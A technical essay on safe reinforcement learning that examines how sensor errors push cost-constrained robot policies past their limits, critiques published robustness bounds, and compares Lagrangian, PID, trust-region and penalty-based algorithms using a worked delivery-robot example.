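Liu and colleagues also connect the vulnerability to the fact that an optimal policy in a tempting problem uses its entire cost limit. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, because the undisturbed policies were all below the limit. The drone on Run used none of its 5 units when undisturbed and still reached a cost of 79 under disturbance, so a few unused units make no difference against increases of this size.

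The robot's distance from dangerous states probably matters more than how much of its cost limit is unused. A car that always drives just below the speed limit incurs no cost, so it uses none of its cost limit, but if it misreads its speed slightly, it can still break the speed limit at nearly every step. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar explanation for tasks with several agents. In discussing errors that raise reward, it notes that high-reward actions may lie close to the edge of what is safe.

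Cars that drive more slowly provide some evidence for this. Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested cars trained with FOCOPS that earned 7% to 15% less than the PPO-Lagrangian car on Run. These cars had no cost at error sizes up to 0.10. The FOCOPS car that Liu and colleagues trained also earned less than their PPO-Lagrangian car, but its cost rose to 25 at an error size of only 0.05, which is much lower than 184 but still five times the limit. Separating the two explanations would require training policies that leave different amounts of the cost limit unused but keep the same distance from dangerous states.

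### Bounds on the damage

Liu and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how much cost an observation error can add. The bounds depend on how abruptly the policy changes between similar states. A policy has smoothness constant L if the total variation distance between its action distributions in any two states is at most L times the distance between those states. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of actions, so an error of size ε changes the probability of any set of actions by at most Lε. If Lε is 0.01, for example, a robot that brakes with probability 0.90 in some state still brakes with probability at least 0.89 when it misperceives that state.

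The simpler bound is for an error that affects only one step. The cost return from state s then rises by at most

2Lε × (p_s·C_m + γC_m/(1−γ))

where C_m is the largest cost of a single step and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering a costly state next. The first term in the brackets covers the next step. The second covers everything afterwards, and assumes that the robot could incur the largest possible cost at every later step.

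The experiments use γ = 0.995, so the second term is 199·C_m, while the first is at most C_m. Liu and colleagues conclude that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states, so that p_s is small. This is sensible advice, but the formula gives it little support, because reducing p_s from 1 to 0 lowers the bound by only 0.5%.

If the error can affect every step, the cost return of a feasible policy is at most

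κ + 2LεC_m × (1/(1−γ) + 4γLε/(1−γ)²) × (max p_s + γ/(1−γ))

where max p_s is the highest p_s of any state. With γ = 0.995 and Lε = 0.01, the first bracket is 200 + 1,592 = 1,792. The second is at least 199, even if the robot can never enter a costly state in one step. The bound is therefore at least

κ + 0.02 × 1,792 × 199 × C_m ≈ κ + 7,132·C_m

But no policy can have a cost return above C_m/(1−γ), which is 200·C_m. The bound is about 36 times this maximum, so it gives no information. Part of the excess comes from an unnecessary factor of 2 in the last step of the proof, where 4γLε could be 2γLε. Without that factor, the bound would still be about 20 times too high.

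Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because it equals κ when there is no error, but this shows only that it is exact at zero error. With a cost limit of 5 and C_m = 1, the bound falls below the maximum of 200 only if Lε is less than about 0.0012, meaning that the error changes the probability of any set of actions by less than about 0.12 percentage points.

A policy can also be much safer than its smoothness suggests. The robot with the scale switches roads abruptly at 1 kg, so its policy has no finite L and neither bound applies. Yet the 0.2 kg error raised its cost return by only 0.4.

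### Training with wrong observations

A designer can prepare a policy for errors by making it more cautious. The robot with the scale could lower its threshold from 1 kg to 0.8 kg. Even if the scale then read 0.2 kg too low, the robot would take the short cut with only a quarter of its parcels, and its cost return would be 4. If the scale were correct, the extra caution would reduce the robot's reward, because it would take the short cut on 20% of trips and earn 6.8 instead of 7.

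Liu and colleagues do this for neural networks by disturbing the observations during training. The agent maximises V_r(π∘ν) subject to

V_c(π∘ν) ≤ κ for every allowed ν

In practice, each agent trains against either cost-raising or reward-raising errors, which are recomputed as the policy changes. The errors start small and grow gradually, because strong errors at the start can keep the agent from exploring. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robust training generally. The effects of errors accumulate over an episode, so strong errors can make a task unsolvable, while weak ones teach the agent little.

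The next table shows the average cost of the trained policies under both kinds of error. The last column shows how much less reward the policies trained on reward-raising errors earn than the original policies when observations are correct.

| Task | Trained on cost-raising errors: cost under cost-raising | Trained on cost-raising errors: cost under reward-raising | Trained on reward-raising errors: cost under cost-raising | Trained on reward-raising errors: cost under reward-raising | Reward lost |
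|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 3.0 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 1.4 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 0.9 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 1.9 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 34% |

The improvement is large. Under reward-raising errors, the car's cost on Run falls from 184 to 0.04. But all of the policies earn less reward when the observations are correct. The drone on Circle loses half its reward, and policies trained on cost-raising errors lose between 10% and 56%. Training is also slow. It took between four hours and seven days per agent, and the designers have to search for errors while they collect data.

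In theory, a policy whose cost return is within the limit under the worst cost-raising error is within the limit under every allowed error, because no other error produces more cost. The table seems to contradict this. All six policies trained on cost-raising errors stay below 5 when tested against such errors, but five of them exceed 5 under reward-raising errors.

Discounting could account for some of these cases, because the table shows undiscounted totals and a total slightly above 5 can correspond to a discounted cost return below 5. But it can't account for the drone on Run. Its episodes last 100 steps, so even if all of its cost came at the end, an average total of 13.5 would still be 8.2 after discounting. The search must again have missed the worst errors. Passing this kind of test shows only that a policy can handle the errors that one particular search found, and others may exist.

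Training on reward-raising errors guarantees less, even in theory. If the policy is feasible under the allowed error that raises its reward most, its reward return under that error is at most the optimum. It earns no more under any other allowed error, so none can make it tempting, but some could still make it infeasible.

Suppose the robot in the second town always takes the main road, which it finds by reading street signs, and has a reward return of 6 and a cost return of 2. On one trip in ten, a camera error could send it through a street market instead, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 40. A reward-raising error would never do this, because the market earns less, so under that kind of error the robot's cost return stays at 2 and it passes the test. If an error does send it there, its reward return falls to 5.7 and its cost return rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8, which breaks the limit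 of 4 even though the robot isn't tempting.

Drone-Circle and Ant-Circle show this pattern. Policies trained on reward-raising errors have average costs of 2.4 and 3.0 under such errors, but 6.8 and 5.7 under cost-raising ones. Still, averaged over all five kinds of error in the study, policies from the method with the weaker guarantee had lower costs in five of the six tasks. This is presumably because the search was better at finding reward-raising errors.

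An older approach, which Liu and colleagues used for comparison, penalises a policy when an observation error changes its action probabilities. It did poorly in their experiment. The ant's cost on Run was 123 under reward-raising errors, and some versions produced robots that earned almost no reward.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues got the opposite result when they retested policies that Liu and colleagues had released. They used errors of 0.10, two to four times as large as those in the original experiment.

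| Policy | Cost, Car-Circle | Cost, Drone-Circle | Cost, Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained on reward-raising errors | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained on cost-raising errors | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Penalised for changing its actions under cost-raising errors | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

On Drone-Run, both policies that had trained with errors did worse than the unprotected one. The penalised policy had no cost, but earned about half as much as the unprotected policy with correct observations. Fan, Jiang and colleagues tested only one policy for each entry in the table, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. Their results show that the protection from training with errors can disappear when the errors are a few times larger than the training was meant for, so a designer has to know in advance how wrong the sensors can be. The results don't show that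 the training fails against errors of the intended size.

They also ran a test outside simulation, with a small robot car on an indoor track. Harmful errors in its processed camera image and speed readings made it leave the track in 17 of 19 runs. Random errors within the same bound didn't make it leave in any of five runs.

The effectiveness of other defenses also depends on the kind of error. Xu, Yao and colleagues train policies against errors that are linked from one step to the next, as when a sensor gradually drifts. On all four tasks, their policies had the lowest cost of the four methods compared under such errors, but policies trained with the method of Liu and colleagues had lower costs under ordinary cost-raising errors.

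### Errors in the model of the environment

Much of the recent work on robust constrained problems assumes that the agent observes the state correctly but that its actions have different effects from those it learned in training. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) and *Fuz-RL* (2026) both take this approach. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library, describes robust safe methods as ones that satisfy the cost limit across a set of possible dynamics, but it can also disturb observations.

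The definitions carry over if we call a policy feasible only when it respects the limit under every model in the set. Suppose the short cut could have anywhere from 10 to 18 close passes. If the robot takes it with probability q, its cost return could be as high as 2(1−q) + 18q = 2 + 16q, so a limit of 4 allows q to be at most 0.125. The best feasible policy now earns 6.5. The earlier policy, which takes the short cut on a quarter of trips, was optimal when the robot knew how many close passes to expect. It is now tempting, because it earns 7 but could have a cost return of 6.

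## What do the definitions imply for algorithms that learn by trial and error?

A learning agent doesn't know in advance which policies are feasible, optimal or tempting. It tries a policy, estimates its reward and cost returns, and changes the policy in whatever direction looks better. Whether this leads it towards tempting policies depends on how its algorithm combines reward and cost.

The robot in the second town is a test case. The slow road has a reward of 2 and no cost, the main road a reward of 6 and a cost of 2, and the short cut a reward of 10 and a cost of 10. With a cost limit of 4, the optimal policy takes the short cut a quarter of the time and the main road otherwise, for an expected reward of 7 and an expected cost of 4.

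### Fixed penalties

The simplest design subtracts a fixed weight w from the reward for each unit of cost and maximises V_r(π) − w·V_c(π). The slow road then scores 2, the main road 6 − 2w and the short cut 10 − 10w.

| Weight w | Highest-scoring policies | Reward return | Cost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Short cut | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Every mixture of main road and short cut | 6 to 10 | 2 to 10 |
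| 0.5 to 2 | Main road | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | Every mixture of slow road and main road | 2 to 6 | 0 to 2 |
| Above 2 | Slow road | 2 | 0 |

As with the multiplier, no weight makes the optimal policy the only one that maximizes the weighted sum of the returns. With a weight just below 0.5, the robot's policy is tempting. With a weight just above 0.5, it is conservative, and its reward and cost returns are both lower than the optimal policy's. This happens because a weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner of the polygon in the reward-cost plane, and the optimal policy lies on an edge between two corners.

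A penalty on the excess alone works better. Suppose the designer subtracts σ × max(0, V_c(π) − 4), so feasible policies lose nothing. With σ = 1, the short cut scores 10 − 6 = 4, and only the optimal policy gets the top score of 7. It remains the only policy with the top score for any σ above 0.5, the optimal multiplier. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that σ may also equal the multiplier. But at σ = 0.5 the short cut also scores 10 − 3 = 7, so infeasible policies also solve the penalised problem.

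The shape of the penalty matters. If the designer subtracts ρ/2 times the square of the excess, a policy on the upper edge with excess x scores 7 + x/2 − ρx²/2. This score is highest at x = 1/(2ρ), which is above zero for every finite ρ. More generally, *CSPO* states that smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as their weight goes to infinity.

An ordinary reinforcement learner can't just add the excess penalty to its reward, because the excess is calculated from the policy's average over trips, not from any single trip. If the robot lost σ points for each close pass beyond the fourth on a single trip, the short cut would score 10 − 6σ and the main road 6. Unless the scores tied, one road would again be best on every trip.

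### Lagrangian updates

A Lagrangian method changes the price of cost during training. For a policy with parameters θ, it alternates between two updates:

θ ← θ + η_θ × gradient of [V_r(π_θ) − λV_c(π_θ)]

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(V_c(π_θ) − κ))

Here η_θ and η_λ are step sizes. The algorithm improves the policy using the current multiplier λ, then raises λ if the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers λ if it is below. PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm in Liu and colleagues' main experiment, works this way.

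Suppose the robot finds the best road at each price before the price changes, with λ starting at 0 and η_λ = 0.1.

| Round | λ | Road | Cost minus limit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short cut | +6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Main road | −2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Short cut | +6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | Main road | −2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Main road | −2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | Main road | −2 | 0.4 |

Rounds 3 to 6 then repeat forever. Over these four rounds the average reward is 7 and the average cost is 4, the same as for the optimal policy. But the robot doesn't use an optimal policy in any round; it alternates between a tempting one and a conservative one.

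The average comes out right because the multiplier keeps a running total of the excess. Each round adds at least η_λ times the excess to λ, so after n rounds

average excess ≤ (λ_{n+1} − λ₁) / (η_λ·n)

In the example, λ never exceeds 1, so the average cost after 100 rounds is at most 4.1. The argument requires only an upper bound on λ, and it gives no guarantee for any particular round.

Temptation affects this algorithm from the first round, when the multiplier is zero. The better the learner optimises, the closer it gets to a reward-maximising policy, and in a tempting problem every such policy breaks the limit. This phase lasts longer if the multiplier rises more slowly. With η_λ = 0.01, the robot takes the short cut in each of the first nine rounds. The experiments in *CSPO* start the multiplier of PPO-Lagrangian close to zero, at 0.001. Higher starting values often made the policies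 too cautious, while low ones could lead to long violations or swings.

Neural networks change gradually instead of jumping from road to road, but they can swing too. Suppose the robot uses only the main road and the short cut, and adjusts the probability q of the short cut in small steps of size η. Its returns are 6 + 4q and 2 + 8q, so the updates are

q ← q + η(4 − 8λ)

λ ← λ + η(8q − 2)

The updates leave q and λ unchanged at the optimum, where q = 0.25 and λ = 0.5. From any other starting point, the pair circles the optimum. While λ is below 0.5, q keeps rising even after the cost has passed the limit, because λ starts to rise only at that point and takes time to reach 0.5. If both updates use the current values of q and λ, the distance from the optimum is multiplied by √(1 + 64η²) each round, an increase of about 0.3% when η = 0.01, until q reaches 0 or 1.

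### Violations that cancel out

Theorists often judge a learner by its regret, the total amount by which it falls short over all rounds. For the cost limit, they can define this total in two ways:

With cancellation: the sum of V_c(π_k) − κ over all rounds k

Without cancellation: the sum of max(0, V_c(π_k) − κ) over all rounds k

In the robot's repeating rounds, the excesses are +6, −2, −2 and −2. They add up to zero if negative excesses can cancel positive ones, but otherwise the total grows by 6 every four rounds and reaches 6,000 after 4,000 rounds. A learner can therefore have very low regret under the measure that allows cancellation while still sending the robot down the short cut every fourth round, and the quiet rounds that follow don't help the pedestrians it passes there.

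According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), all earlier regret bounds for primal-dual algorithms, which update a policy and a multiplier together, allowed cancellation. Such bounds guarantee safety only for the final mixture policy. If the designer stores the robot's four policies and draws one for each delivery, the returns are 7 and 4. If the designer stops training at an arbitrary round and keeps only the latest policy, there is a one in four chance that this policy always takes the short cut.

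Müller and colleagues prove that a primal-dual algorithm can achieve sublinear regret without cancellation. The total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average violation tends to zero even though safe rounds no longer offset unsafe ones. Their proof relies on regularisation, which adds terms to the Lagrangian that make the policy and the multiplier stabilise.

We can see the effect by subtracting τq²/2 from the robot's Lagrangian and adding τλ²/2. The term in brackets becomes 4 − 8λ − τq in the update for q, and 8q − 2 − τλ in the update for λ. With small enough steps, q and λ now spiral inwards, but they settle where the cost return is 4 + τλ, about 4.05 for τ = 0.1, which is above the limit of 4. The regularisation must therefore be weak, or the algorithm must use a limit slightly below the real one.

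An earlier analysis, *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), also counts only the positive parts. Its algorithm begins by following a policy that is strictly within the limit. This phase causes no violations, and the agent loses only the extra reward that a better policy would have earned.

### Damping the swings

The ordinary multiplier update is a form of integral control, in which the response depends on the accumulated error. A PID controller also responds to the current error (the proportional term) and to how fast the error is changing (the derivative term). Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced PID control for multipliers in 2020.

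Suppose the robot adjusts q gradually, and we add 0.05 to the price for each unit by which the cost currently exceeds the limit and subtract 0.05 for each unit below it. With η = 0.01, the swings then shrink by about 1.3% per round instead of growing by 0.3%. The extra term wouldn't help a robot that jumps to the best road at each price, because no price makes a mixture the only best choice.

*CSPO* compares the two kinds of control on nine simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with a cost limit of 25. Five reward a robot for moving forward and penalise excessive speed. The other four reward it for reaching goals or buttons and penalise contact with hazards. With PID control, policies that broke the limit returned to it faster on seven of the nine tasks. The four-legged ant, for example, needed 8.9 epochs of 20,000 steps instead of 14.0.

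PID control also led to more violations on seven of the nine tasks. Even short swings around the limit count as violations when they cross it. PID control also earned less reward on the navigation tasks. On Point Goal, it earned 6.4, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lagrangian. Sun and colleagues found that PID control worked quickly on simple tasks but oscillated on harder ones. They suggest that its settings cause overcorrection because a neural network's response to the penalty weight is highly nonlinear and changes during training.

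### Constrained steps and trust regions

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, includes the limit in every update instead of waiting for a penalty weight to rise. *CSPO* describes each update as a search for the largest estimated gain in reward within the limit, among policies close to the current one. These policies form the trust region, where the algorithm's estimates should still be reliable.

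To make this problem solvable, CPO replaces the returns with straight-line approximations. Let Δ be the change in the policy's parameters, g and a the gradients of the reward return and cost return, and c the current excess over the limit. The update solves

maximise gᵀΔ, subject to c + aᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

where H is a matrix that measures how strongly each parameter change affects the action probabilities, and δ sets the size of the trust region. A step inside the region can lower the estimated cost by at most √(2δ·aᵀH⁻¹a). If c is greater than that, no permitted step satisfies the limit.

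This happens easily at the start of training. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a randomly initialised policy usually needs many updates before it can meet the constraint. It can also happen later, because the true cost curves away from the straight line and the algorithm estimates c and a from a limited number of runs. A step that should end exactly at the limit can therefore end above it.

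When no permitted step is feasible, CPO falls back on lowering the cost as fast as it can:

Δ = −√(2δ/(aᵀH⁻¹a)) × H⁻¹a

The reward gradient g doesn't appear in this formula. The step moves directly toward lower cost, although *CSPO* says that it follows the boundary of the constraint.

Suppose the robot starts by always taking the short cut, and each update can move at most 0.1 of its probability between roads. Replacing a short-cut trip with a slow-road trip avoids 10 close passes, while replacing it with a main-road trip avoids only 8. The fallback therefore moves probability to the slow road. After six updates, the robot takes the slow road 60% of the time and the short cut 40%. It has reached the limit but earns only 5.2.

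From there, the constrained step can raise the reward without raising the cost. Each update adds 0.1 to the main road's probability, taking 0.08 from the slow road and 0.02 from the short cut, which raises the reward return by 0.24. The robot reaches the optimum after eight more updates, or 14 in total. Yang and colleagues call this approach inefficient early in training because it passes through unnecessarily poor policies.

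CPO's guarantee for a single update is also weak. Sun and colleagues give a bound of the same kind for their own trust-region method. If the estimated cost is within the limit, the true cost return of the next policy is at most

κ + √(2δ)·γ·ε_c/(1−γ)²

where ε_c is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the settings for CPO in *CSPO*, the second term is about 1,400·ε_c. If a step costs at most 1, no cost return can exceed 100, so the bound gives no information once ε_c is above about 0.07.

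### Recovering without ignoring reward

Sun and colleagues' method, feasible constraint policy optimization (FCPO), combines a trust region with the penalty on the excess. Every policy is allowed, but an infeasible one loses σ points per unit of excess, so each update has a solution even when the limit can't be met. To compute the update, the algorithm alternates between three simpler problems: improving the policy, adjusting a variable that records the remaining violation, and adjusting a multiplier.

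With σ = 1, the robot that starts on the short cut now moves probability straight to the main road. Each unit it moves there avoids a penalty of 8 and loses 4 in reward, a net gain of 4. Moving that unit to the slow road would avoid a penalty of 10 but lose 8 in reward, a net gain of only 2. The robot reaches the optimum in eight updates instead of 14. If σ is above 2, however, lowering the cost has enough weight that the robot takes the detour through the slow road again. The optimum is the same for every σ above 0.5.

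Sun and colleagues tested FCPO on eight simulated tasks with a limit of 25. The table gives reward first and cost second.

| Task | CPO | PID multiplier | FCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 87.0 / 15.0 | 86.6 / 46.9 | 96.2 / 13.7 |
| Car Circle | 37.3 / 64.7 | 35.6 / 35.0 | 38.7 / 16.1 |
| Point Goal | 20.0 / 26.5 | 9.4 / 28.6 | 21.3 / 29.8 |
| Car Goal | 22.5 / 30.3 | 12.2 / 24.6 | 24.0 / 31.4 |
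| Ant | 3,031 / 14.3 | 3,271 / 30.0 | 3,336 / 17.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,844 / 21.0 | 3,002 / 2.2 | 3,053 / 5.1 |
| Swimmer | 39.5 / 26.7 | 41.3 / 23.2 | 147.4 / 19.4 |
| Humanoid | 6,388 / 0.2 | 6,408 / 36.5 | 6,620 / 5.9 |

The comparison also includes two other methods, FOCOPS and P3O, and FCPO has the highest reward of all five on every task. On the two Goal tasks it also has the highest cost and exceeds the limit. In theory its updates never increase the violation, but the proof covers an idealised version of the algorithm that uses exact quantities. Each policy in the table was trained with only one random seed, so the results don't show how much performance varies between training runs. The CPO and P3O entries for Car Circle are identical, including the standard deviations, which is probably a copying error.

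Sun and colleagues also switched off the randomness in the policies before testing them, so the policy they tested was not the one on which the algorithm had enforced the limit. This can change both returns. If we make the robot's optimal policy always choose its most likely road, it always takes the main road, and its returns fall from 7 and 4 to 6 and 2. In the experiment, the reward on Point Circle was about 47 during training and 96 in the test.

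The method in *CSPO*, constraint-sensitive policy optimization, keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a correction while the policy is over the limit. The price in the policy update becomes

λ + α × max(0, V_c(π) − κ) / ‖a‖²

where a is again the gradient of the cost return and α is a number between 0 and 1. This is a proportional term, as in PID control, but its strength depends on how steeply the cost changes. If the cost return barely reacts to the parameters, the policy must move further to get back within the limit, so the correction is larger. If the cost is steep, a smaller correction avoids overshooting. At α = 0 the method reduces to PPO-Lagrangian.

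The correction is zero for feasible policies, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem. It may be too weak to restore feasibility on its own. For the robot that adjusts q, the cost gradient is 8 and the largest excess is 6, so the correction adds at most 6/64, or about 0.09, to a cost multiplier that has to reach 0.5. *CSPO* proves that a small enough step reduces any violation above a threshold that depends on the gradients and α, but gives no such guarantee for smaller violations.

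The method did well in the experiments, which used five random seeds per task. Recovery is the average number of epochs a policy needed to get back within the limit of 25.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | Cost | Recovery | CSPO: reward | Cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 | 24.3 | 14.0 | 3,232 | 24.5 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 6,415 | 25.5 | 9.7 | 6,497 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 | 24.6 | 26.3 | 2,008 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
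| Hopper | 607 | 22.6 | 20.7 | 1,692 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Swimmer | 64.3 | 30.5 | 8.7 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Car Button | 0.52 | 25.8 | 11.8 | 0.70 | 23.4 | 4.5 |
| Car Goal | 27.7 | 26.8 | 7.2 | 27.1 | 24.0 | 4.2 |
| Point Button | 9.05 | 24.1 | 5.1 | 10.15 | 24.4 | 3.7 |
| Point Goal | 21.8 | 22.0 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 3.1 |

The new method was within the limit on all nine tasks by the end of training, and recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all of them. APPO, a Lagrangian method with a squared penalty, recovered even faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. *CSPO* also claims the best returns on the forward-movement tasks, but on HalfCheetah, FOCOPS (2,871) and the PID method (2,798) earned more while staying within the limit. Even a fast recovery of three epochs means 60,000 steps with a policy that breaks the limit.

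Yang and colleagues also avoid an all-or-nothing choice between reward and safety. Their algorithm raises reward in the states from which the current policy stays safe and reduces the risk of a violation in all other states. It applies to constraints that must hold at every step, not to a limit on expected cost.

### Should an algorithm aim for the limit?

An optimal policy in a tempting problem uses up its whole limit if the agent can mix policies. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and colleagues conclude that a learner should steer towards the limit, even when it is safely below it. Their update for the policy's parameters is

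g − (g·a/‖a‖²)·a − η(V_c(π) − κ)·a/‖a‖

The first two terms raise the reward without changing the cost, at least for small steps. When the robot uses a 60/40 mixture of the slow road and the short cut, these terms add main-road trips and remove trips on the other two routes, in the same proportions as the constrained step. The last term moves the cost towards the limit from either side, and weakens as the cost approaches it. Fan and colleagues prove that the cost return converges to κ if the gradients are exact, the step sizes are suitable and the cost gradient never vanishes.

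The boundary is the right target only if the optimal policy lies there, and the update doesn't check whether it does. Suppose the town raises the limit to 15 and opens the street market, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 40. The problem is no longer tempting, because always taking the short cut earns the highest possible reward at a cost of 10. A boundary-seeking robot would still push its cost up to 15. Its best way to do that is to drive through the market on one trip in six, which lowers the reward return from 10 to 8.83 and adds, on average, five close passes per delivery.

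A restricted policy class can cause the same problem under a tempting limit. The robot at the two identical forks earns 6 at a cost of 2 if it never turns. If it turns a quarter of the time, its cost rises to the limit of 4 and it earns only 4. Fan and colleagues recognise that using up the remaining cost allowance can increase reward only where the reward and cost gradients point in broadly the same direction, but their update pushes the policy towards the limit even where they don't.

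The paper compares the method with two other algorithms, CRPO and ESPO, on one navigation task, SafetyPointGoal1-v0. The method earned the most reward and kept its cost near the limit, while the costs of the other two settled well below the limit. These results appear only as learning curves, and according to the paper, they should not be read as a general ranking of the methods.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite approach. They observe that training is often unstable near the limit, and their algorithm, IP3O, discourages the policy from getting too close. If x is the cost return minus the limit, the penalty is η times

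x, if x ≥ 0

α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x < 0

The penalty for each unit of cost is η above the limit and η·e^(x/α) below it. The penalty below the limit falls almost to zero well inside it, so the robot gains little there by cutting cost further. A linear bonus would keep rewarding it for doing so.

With η = 1 and α = 0.5, the robot's best policy under this penalty is the one at which the penalty and the reward both rise by 0.5 per unit of cost. This happens at x = 0.5 × ln 0.5 ≈ −0.35, where the robot has a cost return of 3.65 and a reward return of 6.83. It gives up 0.17 in reward to stay slightly below the limit.

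Hazra and colleagues claim in a theorem that their penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged whenever η is at least the optimal multiplier. In the example, η is 1 and the optimal multiplier is only 0.5, yet the penalty changes the optimal policy. Their proof assumes that below the limit the penalty is never less than the multiplier times x. But at x = −0.1 the penalty is about −0.09, which is less than 0.5x, or −0.05.

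More generally, where one more unit of cost adds λ to the best reward, the policy's cost settles α × ln(η/λ) below the limit, a distance proportional to α. This fits the main experiments of Hazra and colleagues, which used a limit of 25. On Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks with α = 0.1, IP3O earned high rewards but frequently broke the limit. On the Bullet Safety Gym tasks with α = 1.0, it had the best overall compliance and slightly lower rewards, and it exceeded the limit only on Car Reach, by a negligible amount.

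On speed-limited running tasks with α = 0.5, they report that IP3O got better returns than other methods that respected the limit. They compared it with eight constrained algorithms, including CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID method, but like Fan and colleagues, they present the rewards and costs as curves. IPO, one of the methods they compare with, has a logarithmic penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit from inside, so their description of earlier penalty methods as acting only after a violation isn't true of it.

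The two approaches are more compatible than they seem. Fan and colleagues are right that the optimal policy lies at the limit in a tempting problem with a rich enough policy class. But a learner that aims exactly for the limit, with estimates that are as often too high as too low, will exceed it about half the time. Aiming slightly lower loses little reward if the multiplier is small. For the robot, aiming for 3.5 instead of 4 reduces the reward by 0.25. Nobody has compared the two algorithms directly, so it is unclear whether aiming for a slightly lower limit would work better than a penalty that grows near the real one.

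### Are the benchmark tasks tempting?

A test can show whether an algorithm resists temptation only if the task is tempting at the chosen limit. A designer could look for evidence that it is by training an ordinary learner that ignores the cost. If this learner earns more reward than the best known feasible policy and breaks the limit, the task is probably tempting. Hazra and colleagues include such a learner in their plots, but *CSPO*, Sun and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues don't.

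The running tasks are the most likely candidates, because the agent earns reward for speed but incurs cost when it goes too fast. Hazra and colleagues report that FOCOPS and PCPO, another constrained method, earned more than IP3O on Ant and HalfCheetah but struggled to find feasible policies. In *CSPO*, a method that broke the limit on Car Button earned 1.13, compared with 0.70 for the best feasible method, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

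On Point Goal, by contrast, no method in *CSPO* that exceeded the cost limit earned more reward than the best feasible method. FOCOPS had a cost of 30.8 and earned a reward of only 15.6. The task could still be tempting, because these policies may have been bad at it. It is therefore unclear whether the single task in Fan and colleagues' experiment, which belongs to the same family as Point Goal, meets the condition of their theorem.

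The policies from *CSPO* had average costs of 7.1 on Hopper and 4.8 on Swimmer, far below the limit of 25. Benchmarks report undiscounted totals, so the comparison with the theory is only approximate. But if these tasks are tempting and the networks can represent the necessary mixtures, policies this far below the limit can't be optimal, even if they get more reward than every other method in the table. If the tasks aren't tempting, an ordinary learner that ignored the constraint might have done just as well.

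## What does it cost to guarantee a feasible policy?

An algorithm that stays within the limit on nine benchmark tasks may still exceed it on a tenth, so theorists look for guarantees that hold for every problem of a given size. Meeting such a guarantee takes extra data and some loss of reward. How much depends on whether the limit applies only to the learned policy or also to the policies the agent tries while learning.

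### Relaxed and strict feasibility

A learner with a finite number of trials can't find the optimal policy exactly, so theorists allow it a small error ε. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals. Relaxed feasibility allows the error in both returns:

V_r(π) ≥ V_r(π*) − ε, and V_c(π) ≤ κ + ε

Strict feasibility allows it only in the reward:

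V_r(π) ≥ V_r(π*) − ε, and V_c(π) ≤ κ

In both cases the learned policy has to meet the conditions only with high probability, because an unlucky series of trials can always mislead the learner.

Relaxed feasibility can allow tempting policies. For example, with a limit of 4 and ε = 0.1, it allows a robot policy with a cost return of 4.1 and a reward return of 7.05. Strict feasibility rules out all tempting policies because they all break the limit.

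Neither goal restricts what the agent does while it learns. Avoiding all constraint violations during learning is a separate requirement, which Xu and colleagues call safe exploration.

### How many episodes does a guarantee need?

Vaswani and colleagues assume that the learner has a simulator, which samples a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. A real robot has to travel to a state before it can try an action there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves corresponding results for this online setting, where the agent learns from whole episodes.

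| Guarantee for the learned policy | Samples from a simulator | Online episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) | SAH³ / ε² |
| Strict | SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) |

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. The online results use no discounting, and the reward and cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. The Slater margin ζ is the distance between the limit and the lowest cost return any policy can achieve. All four formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

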